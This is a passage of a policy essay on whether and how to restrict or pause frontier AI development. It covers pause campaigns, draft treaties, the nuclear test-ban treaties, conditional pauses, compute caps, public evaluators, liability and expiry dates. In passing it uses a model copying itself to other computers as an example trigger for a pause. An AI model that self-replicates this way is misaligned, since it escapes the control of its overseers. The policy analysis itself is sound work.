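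Supporters of no restriction can point out that no law required the pauses or the evaluators. Sam Altman wrote on 13 September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* The Trump administration had mostly dismissed fears about AI, CBS News reports, so a strict federal law did not seem close.

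But the companies were not operating in an unrestricted market. California's law on frontier models was already in force, and the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take a model off the market in one evening. The companies also had reason to fear lawsuits and further damage to their security. Any of these could explain the changes, and no published evidence separates their effects or shows that customers left because of the incidents.

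The companies' behavior after public attention fades will be more informative. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said AI companies were sacrificing proper security in their rush to innovate (CBS News). If he is right, companies will cut back expensive precautions once these begin to delay products.

### Does wide access help defenders?

Kapoor and Narayanan have good evidence from computer security. For years, programs that search software for flaws have far outperformed unaided people, and anyone could download them for free. Attackers used them, but defenders used them more effectively, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. The programs became standard defensive tools.

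The authors admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful. Before defences improved, worms caused billions of dollars of damage and teenagers brought down major websites. The authors expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, because these organisations lack the staff to defend themselves. A software company can send a fix to every customer in a day, but a hospital may run the old version for months.

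Biological weapons are a harder case because people can't be patched the way software can. Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on the later steps of an attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI, but they need laws, money and inspectors, so leaving AI developers alone would mean more government work elsewhere.

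The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* similarly supports a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely. It adds that the companies providing access to a model are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. That is a strong argument for closed models, but no company monitors an open-weight model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer.

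### Would the absence of rules last?

People who want AI development to stay unrestricted may not be able to keep it that way. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Huang said he feared the government would overcorrect. In September he said that if companies really could not contain their experiments, the answer would be to shut the laboratories down. If one of the strongest supporters of rapid development would accept a shutdown under that condition, frightened legislators might accept one sooner.

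Kapoor and Narayanan similarly warn that policymakers who neglect resilience will eventually have to take emergency measures that are more burdensome and less effective. Such measures are tempting because a president can impose them alone on a few companies, while resilience requires cooperation among Congress, agencies, hospitals and many others.

Their historical examples show mixed results after a shock. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted the export of encryption software, then relaxed those restrictions after court rulings and policy changes. But the surveillance powers that grew in response to dynamite terrorism lasted.

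The US government's behaviour in 2026 supports the prediction that a hands-off policy will not last. The administration first rejected AI regulation, then drew up a plan for reviewing frontier models. Techdirt, which is scathing about the change, points out that the plan closely resembles one that President Biden's officials had worked out in 2023. In July, officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model on an industrial scale, and the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that the alleged offences were fraud and smuggling, and that open-weight models were not to blame for them. But the Treasury Secretary said he was responding to theft, so the threat was better targeted than the centre suggests.

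Someone who chooses no restriction today may therefore still get rules later, and those rules could raise or lower the risk. In the earlier example with two developers, the risk of disaster was 16% with no rule, 26% with a rule on only the careful developer, and 8% with a rule that bound both and made them safer. Suppose there is an even chance that an accident leads to one of these two rules. If the rule is 80% likely to bind only the careful developer, the overall risk is about 19%, which is higher than the 16% with no rule. If that likelihood is only 20%, the overall risk falls to about 14%, because an accident would probably lead to the rule that makes both developers safer. The overall risk stays at 16% when the likelihood is about 44%. These figures leave out the harm done by the accident itself.

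Legislators who passed a law now could still add hurried restrictions later. But the first law could help them target those restrictions better, because incident reports and audits would show them what had gone wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers among the measures that people on both sides already support. Such measures impose duties on developers, so a government that adopted them to avoid a panic would no longer be leaving AI development unrestricted.

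## Do advocates of restriction have an answer?

A government that decides to restrict AI development will probably adopt less than campaigners ask for. Companies, armed forces and foreign governments will press for exceptions, and the result may be one of the half-measures that do harm. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a global pause, warns supporters in *Pausing AI development might go wrong* to expect a political compromise that "might end up being worse than having no pause at all". Its examples are a national pause that lets worse developers reach advanced AI first, and an international pause that nobody enforces properly.

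### What the campaigns ask for

The table shows how three campaigns' texts deal with exemptions, incumbents, other countries and the end of a pause. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, organised the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.

| Text | Are armed forces exempt? | How to avoid favouring incumbents | Other countries | When the restriction ends |
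|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's proposal | No answer | No answer | A treaty, with sanctions and, in extreme cases, military action against violators | When people know how to build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control |
| FLI's 2023 letter | No answer | No answer | The pause should cover "all key actors" | After at least six months |
| FLI's 2025 statement | No answer | No answer | No answer | When scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and the public strongly supports it |
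| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | No answer | No answer | An international effort with American support | No answer |

The short texts leave so much out because every added detail reduces the number of people willing to sign. PauseAI's failure to mention armed forces matters more, because its proposal is detailed enough to specify the size of the models it covers. Read literally, the proposal would apply to armies too, but a defence ministry would ask for an exemption, and campaigners would find no reply to that request in the proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, ruled out exceptions for governments and militaries in 2023.

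PauseAI's version (2024) would have all members of the United Nations sign a treaty that creates an international agency. Developers would need the agency's approval to train any model above a certain size, for example one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A phone can run a model that small, so many start-ups would need permission, and waiting for it would be harder for them than for large companies.

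PauseAI worries more about the opposite problem, that a pause would let less careful companies catch up with the leaders, whose founders at least took safety seriously. Its answer is that its pause would have no fixed end, so the companies that caught up still couldn't build anything unsafe. This answer works only if the compromise that legislators pass also has no fixed end.

PauseAI's advice to single countries is hard to reconcile with its warning about national pauses. The 2024 proposal and the version by PauseAI (2025) urge individual countries, especially the United States, to pause now. They add that no country can be expected to hold back for long unless others do, so the national pause is presumably meant to last only until a treaty replaces it. But PauseAI expects treaties to take years. The leading American developers are only months ahead of their foreign rivals, so the wait could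 be long enough to produce the outcome PauseAI fears. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, which explains the group's current strategy, Da Rui and Fournes agree that pausing alone is "no long-term answer".

PauseAI's 2025 version proposes a process that no single country can veto, to speed up negotiations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose nearly the opposite for its draft treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by unanimous consent, including on whether to approve special inspections. Either country could then block an inspection of its own sites, which would give the two strongest AI powers some of the protection of a formal exemption. Such a veto might also be necessary to get them to join.

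Under MIRI's proposed treaty, countries that did not join could not get AI chips from members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably reduced the number of nuclear states but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. PauseAI rejects the common assumption that China would refuse to take part. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* cites President Xi Jinping's remark that AI must be "secure and controllable" as a hopeful sign. The remark is weak evidence, because a government can want firm control over its AI companies and still want them to win.

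The Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed its answer about how a pause should end. Its 2023 letter, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), said that governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if companies didn't act quickly. The 2025 statement replaced the letter's six-month minimum with two conditions, scientific agreement and public support, which avoids the pause ending suddenly on a known day. It doesn't explain who would decide that the conditions had been met. Between the letter and the statement, *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) called for licences and for audits before large training runs. ControlAI, another campaign group, proposes requiring a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Both schemes would favour incumbents, as licensing systems usually do.

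PauseAI has made its conditions stricter. A version recorded in April would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the use of a superhuman AI system even if the system were safe (PauseAI, 2026). This would protect small countries from whoever builds the system, but it would also make a permanent pause more likely.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI lab employees, asks only for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people could sign. One signatory from OpenAI wants the option of an indefinite ban, while another promises to fight to prevent a permanent pause. Both could sign because the letter leaves open how a slowdown would end, but they could hardly agree on a law that left the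 same question open.

Early signatures also suggest which companies might not join a voluntary slowdown. A count on the first evening found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter for playing down the danger with the phrase "emerging risks", where he would say extinction. If he is right, legislators who follow the letter may settle for security rules and oversight when a halt is needed.

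### The charge of imagining ideal rules

Holly Elmore, who was campaigning for a pause in AI development, asked on the forum LessWrong in 2023 why so many people who feared AI were reluctant to join her. Some of them had spent the previous year preparing for human extinction. A pause was the first option that had given her hope.

One reader answered that these people had supported regulation when it was a remote possibility and they could imagine a perfect version. Now that it might happen, they had to consider what governments would actually do. The reader cited a botched attempt to ban TikTok and the response to Covid. Elmore replied that if you think everyone is on course to die, it makes no sense to reject a remedy for being imperfect. "Why would you not try?" she asked. Another reader said he wouldn't because he put the risk of extinction nearer 5% than 95% and thought most laws the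 government was likely to pass would do more harm than good. He also asked what concrete rules she had in mind.

Whether a clumsy law is worth having can depend on the starting risk of extinction, as an invented example shows. Suppose the law removes a tenth of that risk but adds two percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny, and the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of extinction is 95%, the law removes 9.5 points and is worth having. If the risk is 5%, it removes only half a point and makes things worse. The two effects balance when the risk is 20%.

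Elmore's reply is much weaker against the claim that a partial rule would raise the risk of extinction itself. Someone who already expects disaster still has reason to oppose a law that makes it more likely. Her reply is somewhat stronger if every developer is almost equally likely to cause the disaster, because moving work from one to another would then barely change the risk.

A reader made the same complaint on the forum again in 2026, asking campaigners to discuss how the pause they would get differed from the one they imagined. The actual pause, the reader suggested, might include an exception that gave the National Security Agency the most advanced AI. A commenter on *Is pausing AI possible* warned that if legislators write a law carelessly, responsible companies will obey its spirit while the least responsible one finds the loopholes.

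Public pressure could also push legislators towards rules that look good but do little. A safety researcher in the 2023 debate compared such rules to bans on plastic straws. He imagined voters turning against a common training method in which people rate a model's answers. A law might then make that method so burdensome that companies replaced it with automated self-improvement, which he thought would be much more dangerous.

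A better-written rule would not satisfy every critic. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose thinks that a global pause that meets its supporters' goals is unlikely, and that even a successful one would do net harm, because enforcing it would raise the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny. Better wording would answer only the first of these objections.

### How the campaigners reply

PauseAI's remedy for a bad compromise is to be "consistent and clear" about what it wants. That may help a sympathetic legislator, but it gives supporters no guidance when an amended bill comes to a vote. None of the campaigns states in its texts which compromises it would oppose. A group could announce, for example, that it would fight any bill that exempted the armed forces or let a cap expire on a fixed date. That would slightly reduce the risk of a bad law, because legislators who wanted the movement's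 support would know what would lose it.

A better reply, from Da Rui and Fournes, is that politicians weaken rules when few voters are paying attention. They describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. They argue that an organised group of voters would make a strict rule easier to pass and harder to weaken afterwards. They defend a simple slogan for similar reasons, since a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They would leave the details to specialists elsewhere.

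Under this division of labour, the movement depends on specialists and legislators for the details that determine whether a rule backfires. PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, so it has little power over the final text. Its leaders accept that a pause needs a technical and legal framework ready in advance, along with public support, agreement among experts, willing governments, and the ability to act quickly after a shocking event. The framework matters most here because legislators with a well-tested draft are less likely to improvise a bad one.

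Campaigners also object that opponents help to make good rules impossible by assuming that such rules can't be made. This is true of cooperation between rivals, where each side's expectations affect what the other does, but less true of exemptions, which legislatures would probably keep adding even if everyone were hopeful.

### Does a partial rule lead to a fuller one?

Some campaigners would accept a weak rule now because they expect it to lead to a stronger one. One writer in the 2026 discussion argued that doing something once generally makes it much easier to do again. A first pause would create inspectors, procedures and proof that governments can control AI. A reader replied that governments learned a lot from Covid, but many people came to resent the restrictions, so the next ones may be harder to impose. The outcome may depend on whether people think the first rule worked and was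 fair.

The legislators who wrote the American state laws on frontier models, which are modest transparency laws, evidently still want to go further. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest of these laws wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI are "likely the only mechanisms" capable of preventing a catastrophe. But they called on the companies to cooperate in a voluntary slowdown, which is different from calling for a stricter law.

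The letter also followed the July attack on Hugging Face, which may explain its urgency better than the laws do. After the attack, even Sam Altman, whom Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a leading proponent of faster AI development, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". If accidents create most of the political will for restriction, an earlier partial rule matters mainly because it affects how governments respond to them. It may help by having trained inspectors and collected reports, or hinder by having convinced legislators that they had already dealt with the problem.

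A weak rule can also legally block a stronger one. AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* urges campaigners to oppose weak federal standards that would stop American states from passing strict ones. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, fears that such standards would work like a moratorium on regulation. A weak state law doesn't carry the same risk, because Congress remains free to do more. Campaigners who accept a modest national rule as a first step have good reason to insist that it set only a minimum, which states could exceed.

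### The test-ban treaties

Nuclear testing has a long record under a partial rule that its drafters meant as a first step. In the 1950s, campaigners wanted to end all tests, largely because explosions in the open air spread radioactive fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and countries carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

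In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. The Americans wanted about seven a year and the Soviets offered three. They settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

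People who doubt that partial restrictions lead to full bans can point to what happened after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and US military leaders had supported it on condition that these continued vigorously. The United States carried out about two thirds of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests after the treaty took effect. Fallout decreased, and the public lost much of its interest in the issue. Countries didn't agree on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until 1996, and it still hasn't entered into force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, haven't done so.

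The long delay also helped incumbents. By 1996 the leading nuclear powers had tested enough to keep improving their weapons with computer simulations. India objected to this when it refused to sign the test ban treaty, and tested its own weapons two years later.

Supporters of first steps can reply that the 1963 treaty greatly reduced fallout, the harm that had worried people most, and committed its members in writing to seek an end to all tests. A later treaty limited American and Soviet underground explosions to 150 kilotons, and scientists got much better at detecting them. Testing eventually almost stopped, even though the 1996 treaty banning all tests has not come into force. The last American test was in 1992, and between 1998 and 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear weapon. The worldwide network of monitoring stations built for the 1996 treaty already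 operates.

None of this proves that the partial treaty brought the complete one closer or pushed it further away. The end of the Cold War probably did more than either treaty to stop the tests. The dispute over inspections suggests that the alternative in 1963 was no treaty, in which case the partial one didn't replace a stronger one. But without it, public anger about fallout might have forced a better agreement a few years later.

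The 1963 test ban treaty better supports the fear that a partial ban delays a full one than the claim that a partial ban is worse than none. France and China would probably have tested anyway, and most of the testing that moved underground did less harm there. But dangerous AI research might not become safer by moving out of sight. A law that banned companies from releasing advanced models but let them use the models internally would resemble the treaty in one worrying way, because it would stop the visible harm while the competition continued. AI campaigners also can't count on having 33 years to get from a partial ban to a full one.

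### Pauses that begin when tests find danger

A conditional pause starts when a model shows a dangerous ability rather than on a set date. For example, a developer might have to stop once its model could complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers, with 80% reliability. The developer could resume only after showing that it had dealt with the danger.

This design mainly counters the problems of pausing too early. It may also attract more support, because companies don't have to give up anything they already do and most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system.

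A conditional rule depends on somebody measuring the danger, which Anthropic struggled to do with its tests of biological knowledge. If each developer runs its own tests, the rule can also penalize honesty, because the developer that looks hardest for danger is the most likely to have to stop, while a careless rival that finds nothing carries on.

The 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of this kind of scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. They could hire a single auditor and all promise to pause if any model failed its tests. Or the law could require every developer to run the tests and pause if the tests revealed dangerous abilities.

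A shared auditor protects a careful developer the most, because its rivals have to stop when it does. But a false alarm at one developer also stops all the others. With five developers and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. According to the paper, agreements of this kind may also violate antitrust law, a problem that also arose for Dario Amodei's September essay. A legal requirement would avoid the antitrust problem, but it would bind only developers within the law's reach.

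A treaty could reach further. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* summarises a plan for countries to pause AI once their official safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which sets out the plan in full, calls it a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Here too, a government that wanted its companies to continue could press its institute to find the risk acceptable, so the institutes would need some independence from their governments.

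No law in force requires a developer to stop training when a test shows that a model is dangerous. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Under it, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer for refusing. But this power applies to models on the market, so a company could take a model off sale and keep using it to build the next one.

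### Limits that bind the leaders first

A cap on capability or compute counters entrenchment by stopping the leaders while others catch up. Two proposals would apply such a cap worldwide. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a moratorium on training above a set amount of compute, and *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposes a limit that would fall as training methods improve.

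A cap can also raise the risk of disaster, because the companies that catch up may be careless. In the earlier example with two developers, suppose a cap lowered the chance that the careful one leads from 70% to 50%. If nothing else changed, the risk of disaster would rise from 16% to 20%. To bring it back to 16%, the cap would have to cut the risk from each developer by at least a fifth. A cap therefore works better against concentrated power than against catastrophe, unless the extra time makes every developer safer.

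The Sanders and Casar bill contains a cap of this kind, but the state laws on frontier models don't.

### No exemption for existing or internal models

Exempting existing models protects their owners from new competitors, and a rule that applies only to models on sale lets companies keep stronger models for their own research. A restriction that also covered existing and internal models would avoid both problems.

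Withdrawing a model that people already depend on is disruptive, as the June shutdown of Anthropic's models showed, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. A regulator could still let customers use existing models while forbidding the models' owners to train them further, as MIRI's treaty would. Developers' internal use of their models is harder to police because outsiders can't see it. California's law partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't oblige them to stop that use.

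The EU exempts older models only until August 2027. A temporary exemption gives existing users time to adapt without giving incumbents permanent protection, so long as legislators don't extend it.

### Evaluators that companies don't pay

Public funding would counter regulatory capture by removing a company's power to reward a lenient evaluator. The money could come from a fee on developers rather than general taxes. If five large developers equally split the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thinks the American testing centre needs, each would pay about $17 million a year. Charging in proportion to revenue would stop the fee from favouring the largest companies.

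Public evaluators have other weaknesses. Governments may underpay them, companies may hire the best ones away, and a president may want them to be lenient with a national champion. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded but tests models by agreement with companies, which can refuse. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so they already have a way to collect money for public evaluators, though Illinois leaves companies to hire their own auditors.

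### Liability that grows with the harm

Liability counters the advantage that fixed compliance costs give large companies, because a developer pays according to the damage it does. PauseAI supports a strict form of liability that would make AI developers responsible for crimes people commit with their systems.

A catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and after an extinction nobody could sue. Courts could deal with part of this problem by awarding extra damages when an accident could have been much worse. If an accident does $1 billion of harm but had a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion, an extra $10 billion in damages would make the developer pay for the risk as well as the harm. But the award would bankrupt most small developers. Compulsory insurance would help victims collect, though insurers might charge newcomers more because they have no track record.

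The capped fines in the state laws on frontier models don't grow with the harm. Europe has gone further through a general law, its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal liability law for AI products in 2025.

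### Expiry dates

An expiry date helps keep a rule from becoming permanently entrenched, because the companies that benefit from the rule have to defend it again when it runs out. The expiry date also gives legislators a chance to replace an outdated threshold. None of the four laws on frontier models expires as a whole, but the bipartisan draft in Congress would block state laws on AI development for only three years.

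Putting an expiry date on a training limit is dangerous because developers could prepare for the day it ended, and companies could delay its replacement just by keeping Congress from agreeing on one. Campaigners who fear a sudden jump should therefore want training limits to continue until legislators replace them. An expiry date does much less harm on a licence requirement, an exemption or a ban on stricter state laws, because letting one of these lapse doesn't release an overhang.
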